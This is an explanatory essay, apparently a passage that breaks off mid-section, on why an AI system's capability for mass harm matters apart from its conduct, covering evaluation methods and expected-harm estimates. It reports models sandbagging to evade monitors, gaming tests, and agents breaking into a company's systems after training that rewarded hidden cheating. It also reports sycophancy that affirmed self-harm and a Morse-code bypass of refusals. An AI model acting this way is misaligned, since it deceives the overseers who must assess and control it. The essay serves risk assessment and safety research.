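# Why an AI system's capability for mass harm matters even when it is not acting on it

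## The question and the terms it needs

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now test their most advanced systems for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as breaking into the computers that run essential services or helping someone build a biological weapon. A system may have such an ability and never use it harmfully. Some people who work on AI safety hold that the ability is reason for fear however well the system behaves. Others reply that nobody judges a powerful person by power alone, and that the same should go for an AI system.

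Suppose an electricity company gives an AI system the software that controls its substations and asks it to find and repair faults. The system finds a serious flaw, writes a fix and reports what it did. With the same skill, it could have written a program that used the flaw to cut off power to several million people for weeks, causing deaths in hospitals and unheated homes. Nobody asked for that program and the system did not write it. Should a judgement of the system's safety consider that it could have, and if so, what does that add?

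The case is hypothetical but not far-fetched. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) names Anthropic's model Claude Mythos as an example of a system with frontier cyber-offence capabilities, and recommends continuous study and monitoring of such systems. It judges that current capabilities are still insufficient to cause a loss of human control over AI, but notes that today's systems have used limited versions of the relevant skills in some scenarios.

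### What the system could do and what it would do

A *capability* is what a system could do if it, or someone using it, tried. The substation system has the capability both to repair the software and to black out a region. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, applies the word to both humans and AI systems and adds that a capability holds "in specific conditions".

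*Propensity* is how likely a system is to attempt a given kind of action in given circumstances. In the example, it is how likely the system would be to write the attack if a user asked for it, or if an attack offered a shortcut through a task with a tight deadline. *Conduct* is what people have observed the system do, in tests and in use. In the example, this is a single repair, which the system did well. Conduct is evidence about propensity, and it is strongest for circumstances similar to those in which people observed it.

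Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the difference between capability and propensity a mathematical form. For capability they use a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance of success at a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers P. The formula for propensity multiplies two such curves, one that rises past a lower limit and one that falls past an upper limit, so success peaks in a band between the limits. For example, a system too averse to risk would never touch the substation code, while one not averse enough might install an untested correction on a live grid. If the upper limit goes to infinity, the formula reduces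 to the one for capability. "Success" in the capability formula means success at whatever task someone sets, so greater skill at this kind of work helps with the attack as well as the repair.

Across six families of language models, the two measures together predicted performance better than either did alone. But the researchers tested only mild propensities (a preference for red over blue, aversion to risk, sociability, and readiness to answer beyond one's knowledge) and used easy multiple-choice questions to bring them out. The result supports the distinction, but it does not show that anyone can measure an inclination towards mass harm.

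*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to dangerous behaviour. The researchers gave each model two simulated tools that would finish the same job, one safe and one harmful, and explicitly warned it against the harmful one. The safe tool then kept returning errors. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8% on their measure of choosing the harmful tool. When the researchers gave that tool an innocent-sounding name, without changing its function or the warnings, the score rose to 59.3%, even though the model's capabilities were the same.

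### What surrounds the system

An *affordance* is a tool, permission or access that lets a system turn a capability into an effect. If the electricity company gives the system a copy of its software on an isolated machine, the system can write the attack but can't deliver it. Access to the live network would let it do so. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) treats capability as an upper limit and affordances as one factor in how close a system gets to that limit in a given setting.

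Regulators have adopted this vocabulary. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers the general-purpose models that could pose the widest risks, lists 14 capabilities and 10 propensities as potential sources of risk. It also lists 13 affordances and features of the setting, including the number of users and how easily an attacker could remove a model's guardrails. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, interprets the Code as requiring developers to consider more than what a model can do.

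A *safeguard* is a measure outside the system's own motives that prevents, limits or reveals harmful action. The company might require an engineer to approve every correction, or keep a log of every command. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word for any protective measure, which would include training a model to refuse harmful requests. The narrower definition is more useful here because a trained refusal is a propensity, and if it also counted as a safeguard, people would count the same evidence of safety twice.

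How well safeguards work also depends on the capability they are meant to contain. A system that can break into a utility's computers may also be able to escape the machine that confines it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) makes the general point, and reports that researchers dispute whether any safety measures would suffice for highly capable systems. So the capability to attack the grid matters to the judgement at least because it affects how far the company can rely on its own safeguards.

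Harm could result from *misuse*, in which people use a system's capabilities for their own ends. For example, a contractor with a grudge could ask the substation system for the attack and get it. Harm could also result from *misalignment*, in which a system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. The system might disable substations because this helps it complete some task, though nobody wanted it to. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a system need not be malevolent to behave dangerously, because badly specified objectives, harmful users and unsafe institutional incentives can each produce such behaviour. They also reject the simple inference that a more capable AI is more dangerous, because a system's effects depend on what it may do, who uses it and which safeguards surround it.

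### Two senses of "latent"

People often call an unused capability *latent*, whether or not anyone knows it exists. In the substation case, the company may know that its system could write the attack. In other cases, nobody has discovered the capability yet. GPT-3, an early large language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did markedly better on some problems when prompted to write out its reasoning step by step.

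*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives a more worrying example, of a system that consistently supplied bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the system's release. Its failure to refuse requests in Morse code was probably more surprising than its having the information, but developers had still released something that could do more harm than they knew.

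If a system has had a known capability and many occasions to misuse it, its good behaviour is at least some evidence of restraint. But when a capability appears only with a prompt nobody has found, that may be the only reason there have been no attacks. The same document says current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, so a developer may have such a system without knowing it.

### Hazard and risk

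Safety engineers distinguish a *hazard*, a potential source of harm, from a *risk*, which combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A garden swimming pool is a hazard to small children. The risk depends on whether children live nearby, whether the pool has a fence and whether an adult is watching. A fence makes drowning less likely but no less severe, while draining the pool removes the hazard.

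A capability for mass harm looks like a hazard in this sense, with safeguards as the fence, but the fit depends partly on how "hazard" is defined. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety arguments for advanced AI, uses the wording "potential source of harm", which a capability easily satisfies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a hazard as an event or activity that could cause harm. Under that definition, the hazard would be the attack on the grid, and the capability would be one of its preconditions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* also raises the related question of whether a badly specified goal is always a hazard, or only when the system that has it is also superintelligent and scheming.

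Much of the dispute about capability is about the distinction between a hazard and a risk. Critics of the fearful view say it treats a hazard as though it were already a risk. Its defenders can answer that safety engineers start by identifying hazards, before anyone has estimated how likely they are to cause harm, and that the worst hazards deserve attention at that stage.

### The argument from capability

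Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The system could cause mass harm (death, injury or damage on the scale of a major catastrophe, up to the destruction of civilisation) if it, or someone using it, tried.
2. An attempt could come about through misuse or misalignment, and the system's good conduct so far does not rule out either.
3. If nobody can rule out an attempt, and a successful one would cause mass harm, then the capability is reason for fear.
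4. So the capability is reason for fear, however well the system has behaved.

This conclusion says only that some reason for fear remains, and it allows good conduct to reduce that fear. Someone who thinks conduct is irrelevant would need to show that no record, however long, could lower the chance of an attempt enough to matter. The step from "nobody can rule it out" to "reason for fear" can be challenged, because people can rule out very little. A careful defender would require the chance to be more than negligible, and would then need to say roughly how large it is.

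The best-known form of the argument in AI evaluation is a rule of thumb from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. The paper divides tests for extreme risk, some of which were already being developed, into tests of whether a model has dangerous capabilities and tests of whether it has the propensity to use them harmfully. It calls the second kind alignment evaluations. Its examples of extreme harm include tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and severe disruption of the social and political order.

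The heuristic is that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. An evaluator lists what the model can do and judges whether extreme harm could follow if the model or its users behaved in the worst way. For cyber-offence, the relevant skills include finding vulnerabilities, writing code that exploits them, making good decisions once inside a network, and evading detection. A model that lacks one of these skills may still be dangerous because, as Shevlane and colleagues observe, a user, hired workers or another AI system can sometimes supply it.

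This procedure does not estimate how likely misuse or misalignment is. The assumption serves to sort models, and a model classed as dangerous can still be deployed if its developer has very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance, from alignment evaluations, that it will behave as intended. Propensity therefore affects the decision about deployment but not the sorting. The substation system would count as highly dangerous under this rule on the day it made its flawless repair, and the company might reasonably keep using it.

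There are two reasons to sort by capability first. First, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* found that research on propensities was still sparse in 2026, while there was more evidence on capabilities. Second, large-scale harm is hard to cause. Shevlane and colleagues note that even well-resourced terrorist groups determined to cause it often fail. If lack of ability has stopped many people who wanted to cause such harm, a system that supplies the ability removes an important obstacle.

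### The argument from comparable human power

The counterargument starts from a person. Imagine a security engineer who knows the same substation software and could cause the same blackout.

1. Some humans have the power to cause mass harm.
2. People judge such a human by character, record and circumstances, and where these are good they do not fear the person for the power alone.
3. The same standard should apply to an AI system with comparable power, unless there is a relevant difference between the two.
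4. There is no difference large enough to change the standard.
5. So people should judge the AI system by its propensities, conduct and circumstances, and should not fear it for its capability alone.

Some researchers who study dangerous AI behaviour accept much of this. Sehwag and colleagues introduce their benchmark by appeal to human risk assessment, which judges "not just capability, but intent". *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) borrows from criminology the idea that harmful behaviour arises when motive and capability are present and control is absent or ineffective. On that model, an engineer who has the skill but no motive, and who works under effective supervision, gives little cause for alarm.

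The criminological model also lends some support to the other side. Its version for AI replaces absent control with the system's own ability to evade monitoring, by recognising its situation, concealing what it can do, persuading its overseers or sabotaging the controls. Several of these are skills, so a sufficiently capable system could weaken the control that was supposed to make its capability tolerable.

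The most contested step is the claim that no relevant difference exists, since a system's record may not reveal its character the way a person's does. Both sides can agree that the substation system has the capability and that its propensities matter. They disagree about what to assume while there is little evidence about those propensities. Those who follow the heuristic assume the worst until they have strong assurance, while those who accept the human comparison trust the system more as it builds a good record.

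### Fear, precaution and the verdict "unsafe"

Both arguments above end in a claim about fear. In debate, people go on to conclude that the capability calls for precautions, or that the system is unsafe, but those conclusions need separate support.

Fear is an attitude towards a possible outcome, and it can be reasonable when the outcome is improbable but terrible. A precaution is an action, and whether to take it depends on the size of the danger, the precaution's drawbacks and whether it would work. "Unsafe" is a judgement about a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or malfunction. It defines a *safety case* as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given operational context. Under these definitions, the same model could be safe on an isolated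 machine and unsafe on the live grid.

In practice, these judgements do not always agree. If the electricity company isolates the system and has an engineer check every correction, it may have a good case that the arrangement is safe, but that case will depend on precautions that the system's capability made necessary. An employee might still fear what would happen if someone stole the model and ran it elsewhere. An error-prone system that crashes one substation a month is unsafe, but it gives nobody reason to fear a catastrophe.

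The heuristic of Shevlane and colleagues most directly supports precautions, because it is a rule about how to treat a model. The human comparison is strongest as an objection to fear. It still allows precautions, since a company can trust its security engineer and still log her commands. Whichever conclusion someone draws, the argument from capability needs its first premise, that the system is capable of the harm. The imaginary case assumes that the system could black out a region, but with a real system somebody has to find out whether it could.

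## Finding out what a system could do

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* tests whether an AI system could do something that would enable mass harm. Evaluators have to build it from safe tasks, because they can't ask a system to black out a real region to see whether it succeeds. They choose a route to mass harm, find the step that most limits attackers today, and build a safe task that stands in for that step. They then draw out the system's best performance, compare it with what people can do, and decide what the result rules out. A poor choice at any stage changes what the score means.

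### From a feared attack to a safe task

The route has to be specific enough to test. An evaluator can test whether a person with no laboratory training could use the system to make a virus from its genetic sequence, but "the system could be dangerous in biology" is too vague. For the substation system, the route might be that an attacker gets into the electricity company's network, finds a flaw in the control software, writes a program to exploit it, and keeps the power off while engineers try to restore it. Shevlane and colleagues recommend covering as many plausible routes as possible, but they expect evaluators to miss some, especially with highly capable models that could find routes of their own.

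An AI system adds the most danger when it helps with the step that currently stops attackers. Suppose many criminals can already get into the company's office network, but hardly any of them understand the control software. The company would learn little from testing the system on writing fraudulent emails, however well the system did, and much more from testing it on finding flaws in control software.

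Identifying the limiting step depends largely on expert judgement, which can be wrong. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) found that 55% of novices working without AI managed to keep human cells alive in the laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues had expected novices to find this hard, because people usually learn the sterile technique from a mentor. Other tasks in the study were considerably harder than the experts had thought.

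The stand-in task should need the same skill as the dangerous step without producing anything dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a good example. OpenAI wanted to know whether GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, had skills that could help someone design a biological weapon. It gave the model laboratory measurements for about half of 411 mutations of a well-studied human protein and asked it to predict the rest. The data were unpublished, so the model could not have memorised the answers. Predicting how this protein behaves is harmless, but OpenAI believes it draws on some of the skills needed to design a pathogen.

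### Getting the best performance out of the system

*Elicitation* is the attempt to get a system's best performance in a test. Evaluators may try different prompts, give the system software tools, train it further on similar tasks, or let it work for longer. They do this because a determined attacker would do it too.

An evaluator who scores refusals as wrong answers will miss skills that a user could reach by getting around the refusals. OpenAI asked Astra 156 questions about why laboratory procedures had gone wrong. The model scored 48.4%, or 63.5% after OpenAI adjusted for refusals. For its most sensitive biological tests, OpenAI also uses a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the usual training to refuse.

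Computing time can matter just as much. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a set of short cyber tasks on which it normally limits a model to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The limit lets AISI compare old models with new ones, but according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it also understates what the best models can do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks under the limit, and it always solved the sixth too when AISI removed the limit.

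*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It found that performance rose log-linearly with the computing budget, meaning that each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount of progress. The researchers saw no plateau, so it isn't clear where the gains would stop, and any score they reported depends partly on where they capped the budget.

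### Comparing the result with people and drawing a line

A score of 48% is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions are. OpenAI gave its troubleshooting questions to 12 scientists with doctorates and set its threshold at the 80th percentile of their scores, which was 36.4%. Astra easily passed that threshold, even with its refusals counted against it.

AISI measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. It timed experts on over a third of its short cyber tasks and relied on estimates for the others. But tasks that are hard for people aren't always hard for a model. Irregular, a firm that tests models' offensive cyber skills, sorted a set of challenges by predicted difficulty. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the "hard" challenges and only 30% of the "medium" ones.

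Evaluators then have to say what the result rules out. In the protein test, OpenAI scored the predictions by R², the share of the variation in the measurements that the predictions account for. Its threshold was 0.60, and Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI reasons that the task is more constrained than designing something new, so a model that does badly on it probably can't design something new either. The helpful-only version scored 0.35, which suggests that refusals did not lower Astra's score.

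This argument is sensible, but it depends on the threshold being roughly right. OpenAI calls the threshold preliminary, says setting one was difficult, and chose it after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. If a system scoring 0.35 could already help a weapons designer, the argument would fail.

### Why a pass and a failure are not equal evidence

When a system succeeds at a task, there is at least one way to get it to do the task. When it fails, the evaluators know only that their way didn't work. Write h(s) for how far the system gets under a set-up s, meaning a particular combination of prompt, tools, computing budget and extra training. If S is every set-up that someone might use and T is the much smaller number that the evaluators tried, then

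max over T of h(s) ≤ max over S of h(s).

The two sides are equal only if the evaluators happened to try one of the best set-ups.

A capable system might fail a test for several ordinary reasons. The evaluators may have prompted it badly, given it the wrong tools, or stopped it too early. It may also have got stuck on a part of the task unrelated to the skill being tested. In Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview never got past the office computers. AISI therefore declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

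A system may also underperform deliberately, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this undetected in adversarial tests, where OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. This is evidence that Astra can sandbag when instructed to, but not that it has ever done so on its own initiative. It does mean evaluators can't assume they would notice if a model did. A system may also behave differently because it recognises a test, a related problem that matters most when people judge its conduct.

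How much a failure is worth can be put roughly in numbers. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the system has the capability, and let m be the probability that the test would miss it. Assume that a system without the capability always fails. After a failure, the probability that the system has the capability anyway is

pm / (pm + 1 − p).

If evaluators think there is a 50% chance that a system has a dangerous capability, and their test misses a real capability one time in ten, a failed test lowers that chance to about 9%. If the test misses half the time, the chance is still 33%. If the system can hide the capability whenever it chooses to, the miss rate is close to 100% and the evaluators learn almost nothing from the failure. Nobody knows the miss rate of a real test, but evaluators can lower it by trying harder, for example by removing refusals and raising the budget until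 the score stops improving.

A passing score can mislead too, because a model sometimes reaches the right answer without the skill the test was meant to measure. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated because the model had seen old flaws in training. In one case Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one, and used that. OpenAI also retired a biology test after noticing that some earlier versions of the model had used the name of a setting in the test software to work out how many correct answers to look for.

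In these cases, evaluators need to check how the system succeeded. Once they confirm that a success is genuine, it proves that the system has the capability in the test setting, however often it fails elsewhere.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus applies the same reasoning to harm. The worst behaviour evaluators find in a test is typically only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. It gives the example of GPT-4o, whose excessive flattery and agreement with users OpenAI's tests reportedly missed in April 2025. The model went on to affirm some people's unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. Testing helpful-only versions, supplying tools and making small changes to a model's internal workings can raise the lower bound, but the contributors judge that established methods still can't give high-confidence assurance about a model's worst-case risks.

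### A simulated attack on a company's network

AISI's main test of whether a model can carry out a whole attack is a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where the model has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into 9 milestones, including stealing passwords and moving from one machine to another. The model can use standard security-testing software and up to 100 million tokens. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

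AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports results from April 2026, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and Mythos Preview averaged 22. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. AISI then tested a newer version, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, so the limit suggested by the earlier failure lasted only weeks.

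With only ten attempts each, the difference between 3 and 6 completions could be luck. Individual attempts also varied a lot around the averages. If three attempts reached step 32 and the average was 22, the other seven must have averaged about 18. For an attacker who can keep trying, the completion rate matters more than the average number of steps. At a 30% success rate, five independent attempts would give about an 83% chance of at least one success.

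But that calculation holds only if failed attempts have no consequences, which was true in the simulation but often isn't in real life. The simulated network had no active defenders or defensive software, and setting off alerts didn't count against the model. The model also started with access to the network. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once someone has given it access, but says it can't tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The test also doesn't measure the model's propensity to attack, since AISI explicitly told it to.

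### Novices in a biology laboratory

The network test measures what a system does by itself. For biological weapons, the more pressing question is often what a person could do with a system's help. Hong and colleagues studied this in a randomised trial in summer 2025, using tasks that together model how someone would make a virus from its genetic sequence.

The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, ran without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training but no instruction in technique. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which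 group each participant was in.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), against five in the internet group (6.6%), so AI gave no significant benefit. The AI group had higher success rates, however, on four of the five individual tasks. The most notable gap was in growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), and it narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059).

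When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes a small reduction in success as well as a substantial increase. AI users also got further through the procedures, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

The trial could have missed a real effect of AI, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. But the result is evidence against a very large effect from these models when used by these people.

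The result is surprising because leading models had already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The researchers chose the models partly for those scores. In a companion study, experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, compared with 12% of the internet group.

Hong and colleagues suggest that the written tests leave out much of what makes laboratory work hard for a beginner. Experts write the questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. The models often gave wrong information for the DNA task, and participants could not reliably spot the errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching.

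The worst behaviour found in testing is a lower bound on what a model can do, but a high score can still overstate the real-world effect. How much the capability helps someone cause harm depends on the person and on the other obstacles they face.

The trial may also have understated how much the models could help. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine. A more practised group might have got more out of the same models, which are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. On the other hand, they supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

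### What "cannot rule out" means

An evaluation can support the conclusion that a system has a capability, that it lacks it, or that the evidence doesn't settle the matter. "Cannot rule out" expresses the last of these and doesn't mean that the system probably has the capability.

On its own, the phrase can mean almost nothing, because a developer that had run no tests could truthfully say it about any model. It becomes informative when tests that were good enough to rule out the capability in a weaker model can no longer rule it out in the current one. For example, a company might test its system on an easier version of the substation attack. If the system failed, that would be some reason to think the real attack was beyond it. Success would remove that reassurance without showing that the system could carry out the real attack.

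OpenAI made a finding of this kind about Astra on 7 August 2026. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human intervention. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

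OpenAI had assessed its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower "High" level. Based on a few days of preliminary tests and expert opinion, it said it could not rule out Critical for Astra. This was enough to trigger stricter precautions while testing continued.

On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the threshold. The additional evidence included expert-led tests that measured the capability more directly. Astra found flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's confinement and ran commands on the computer. It also found several flaws in a well-protected operating system and used them to gain full control from an ordinary user's account. These flaws were previously unknown, so memorising old ones can't explain the results.

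Irregular's outside tests partly support OpenAI's finding. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none in the most difficult category, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. These failures don't refute OpenAI's finding, because Astra could fail under one set-up and succeed under another, and OpenAI and Irregular may define "hardened" differently.

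It is debatable whether OpenAI's published examples, a browser and an operating system, amount to "many" critical systems. OpenAI wrote the definition and judged whether its own model met it, and it had a commercial reason to prefer the lower level.

The designation does not by itself show that Astra could cause mass harm. Breaking into a well-protected system is one step toward catastrophe. Whether people would die depends on what the system controls and how quickly its owners could restore it.

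## Estimating the risk that a capability carries

A test can establish that a system is able to break into a well-protected computer without telling anyone how much harm to expect from it. That also depends on how often the system, or somebody using it, would try to cause harm, how often an attempt would work, how bad the result would be, and how many occasions for an attempt arise. Write N for the number of occasions, p for the chance of an attempt on each one, s for the chance that an attempt succeeds, and H for the harm if it does. Then

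expected harm = N × p × s × H.

Expected harm is the average harm across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 million has an expected harm of $1,000, although the actual loss will be either $1 million or nothing.

The system's propensity and its users' intentions determine p. Capability, affordances and safeguards mostly affect s and H. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same formula for attacks by people who have AI help, but split the number of occasions into the number of attackers and the number of attacks per attacker per year. They call capability an "imperfect proxy" for risk, and built the formula because AI developers usually test for a capability and add precautions once a model passes some level, without measuring the risk itself.

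### Two invented systems

The figures in this table are made up, to show how the factors combine.

| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of an attempt, per task | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 10% | 50% |
| Harm if it succeeds | $1 million | $1 billion |
| Expected harm, per task | $10 | $5,000 |

System B attempts harm a tenth as often as System A, but its attempts are five times as likely to succeed and do a thousand times as much damage, so it carries 500 times the risk. Anthropic has similarly said that a real system, Claude Mythos Preview, was both its best-aligned model and the one that carried the most risk.

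Counting incidents would give the opposite ranking. Over a million tasks, System A would cause harm about ten times and System B about five times, so a customer who looked only at the number of incidents would choose B.

How well would B have to behave to be no riskier than A? Its expected harm per task would have to fall to $10, so p would have to be

$10 ÷ (0.5 × $1 billion) = 1 in 50 million.

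That rate is 500 times lower than B's actual rate and 5,000 times lower than A's. Nobody could confirm it by watching a few thousand well-behaved tasks, but developers run models on a scale where it would matter. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts to identify four evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. Over that many tasks, a system that attempted harm once in 50 million tasks would make about ten attempts.

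Better conduct can compensate for greater capability. If B could do at most $2 million of damage, the two systems would carry equal risk, and if it could do less than that, B would be safer. Most of the gap in the example comes from the assumed thousandfold difference in harm, and whether real systems differ this much is an empirical question.

The argument from capability holds only if p and s are both above zero. If either were truly zero, the product would be zero however capable the system was. The ability to black out a region would add no risk if the system would never attempt harm and nobody could ever make it do so, or if its attempts were certain to fail.

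Even a small chance that p is not zero can make the expected harm large. Suppose a company is 99.9% confident that System B would never attempt harm, but thinks there is a 0.1% chance that B would attempt it once in every 1,000 tasks. The average chance of an attempt on each task is then one in a million, and the expected harm is $500 a task, still 50 times that of System A.

### Putting real numbers into the formula

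Murray and colleagues show how hard this is in practice. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, broke each into steps, and estimated the risk both with little or no AI and with AI. The comparison matters because it excludes harm that criminals would have caused anyway. They asked nine cybersecurity experts for estimates on one kind of attack, and also experimented with using language models as simulated experts.

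In seven of the nine cases, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk. No single factor explained most of the increase. AI seemed to increase the number of attackers and attempts, the chance that an attack would succeed, and the damage it would do. The experts' estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than for probabilities. This makes mass harm harder to estimate, because H is often the factor that matters most. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions, but hope that published estimates will help experts find where they disagree.

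The risk also depends on who can use the model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calculates the expected harm for each route to an attack and adds up the results, with a separate term for how exposed each route is under a given kind of release. The same model can therefore carry very different risks depending on whether a developer gives it to a few partners or to everyone.

Multiplying the factors can mislead if they aren't independent. Suppose a system attempts harm only in the rare situations where it would get away with it. An evaluator who measured p in one set of tests and s in another would multiply two low numbers and underestimate the risk, because s would be high whenever the system tried. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against a single risk equation for all AI catastrophes, since misalignment, misuse and organisational failure work in different ways. The formula is best applied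 to one of these routes at a time.

### Misuse, theft and retraining

Building a system that has no inclination to cause harm would address only part of p, because some attempts don't start with the system.

The simplest case is misuse. The contractor with a grudge could tell the substation system that he is testing the company's defences and needs a working demonstration of the flaw. Security staff make requests like this for good reasons, so a system that refused them all would be much less useful for repairs. He could also divide the work into pieces that each look harmless. In *At a glance*, an index to their essays, Narayanan and Kapoor compare trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can use for bad things. If users tricked an otherwise harmless System B into an attack once in ten million tasks, the expected harm would be $50 a task, five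 times that of System A.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model. If someone stole the weights, the developer could no longer watch for suspicious requests or close the thief's account. RAND, a research organisation, has a classification of the attackers who might try to steal weights. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* adapts this classification to people who use AI to attack others, from low-skilled attackers to those with the resources of a state.

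Outsiders have gained access to a restricted model without stealing its weights. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners because it could enable cyberattacks. On 7 April 2026, the day of the announcement, members of a private online group reportedly gained access using a contractor's access and information from a data leak at another company. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* says they used it for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. ETV Bharat's *Mythos Compromised?* (2026) says they avoided cybersecurity work to reduce the risk of detection. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's environment. The absence of harm seems to have depended on the group's intentions, so it is weak evidence about the model's propensities.

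Retraining can change what a system tends to do while leaving its abilities largely intact. Someone who stole a model could train it further to remove its refusals, producing something like OpenAI's helpful-only versions.

Developers can also make a model's behaviour worse without meaning to. In July 2026, during a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal attributes their behaviour partly to training that had rewarded undetected cheating, which reinforced both cheating and hiding it. The other causes it gives are impossible tasks, poor confinement and safeguards that OpenAI had deliberately switched off. If this explanation is right, a developer with good evidence about one version of a model needs to check again after further training.

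This means that a developer can't get p to zero by giving the system good motives. But p may still be small, because few people want to cause mass harm, developers can make theft difficult, and some attackers would succeed without AI.

### Harm that allows no second attempt

The formula treats a million small losses and one enormous loss as equal if their expected harm is the same. It doesn't account for people learning from small losses.

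Over ten million tasks, System A would succeed in causing harm about 100 times, for a total loss of $100 million. But if engineers noticed the first success and fixed the cause, the loss would be about $1 million. Engineers could learn from System B's first success too, but only after a loss of $1 billion, and they could not learn from it at all if it destroyed the institutions that would have investigated it.

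Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between disasters after which people can rebuild and those after which they cannot. In their account, even a civilisation-scale catastrophe is not existential if humans survive, keep or can restore the capacity for a viable future, and keep or can recover meaningful control over that future. A regional blackout would be recoverable in this sense, even if people died in it.

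Observing smaller harms can still help estimate the risk of larger ones. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project that uses AI forecasters to predict AI disasters of many sizes, from the loss of a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. People can check the forecasts of smaller disasters, which might help them judge the forecasts of larger ones. However, larger disasters may have different causes, and a record of small, corrected failures is weak evidence about a failure that can't be corrected.

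### Could safety work make the first failure worse?

If the size of the first failure matters so much, anything that delays it while systems grow more powerful could be dangerous. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that safety work may cause such a delay.

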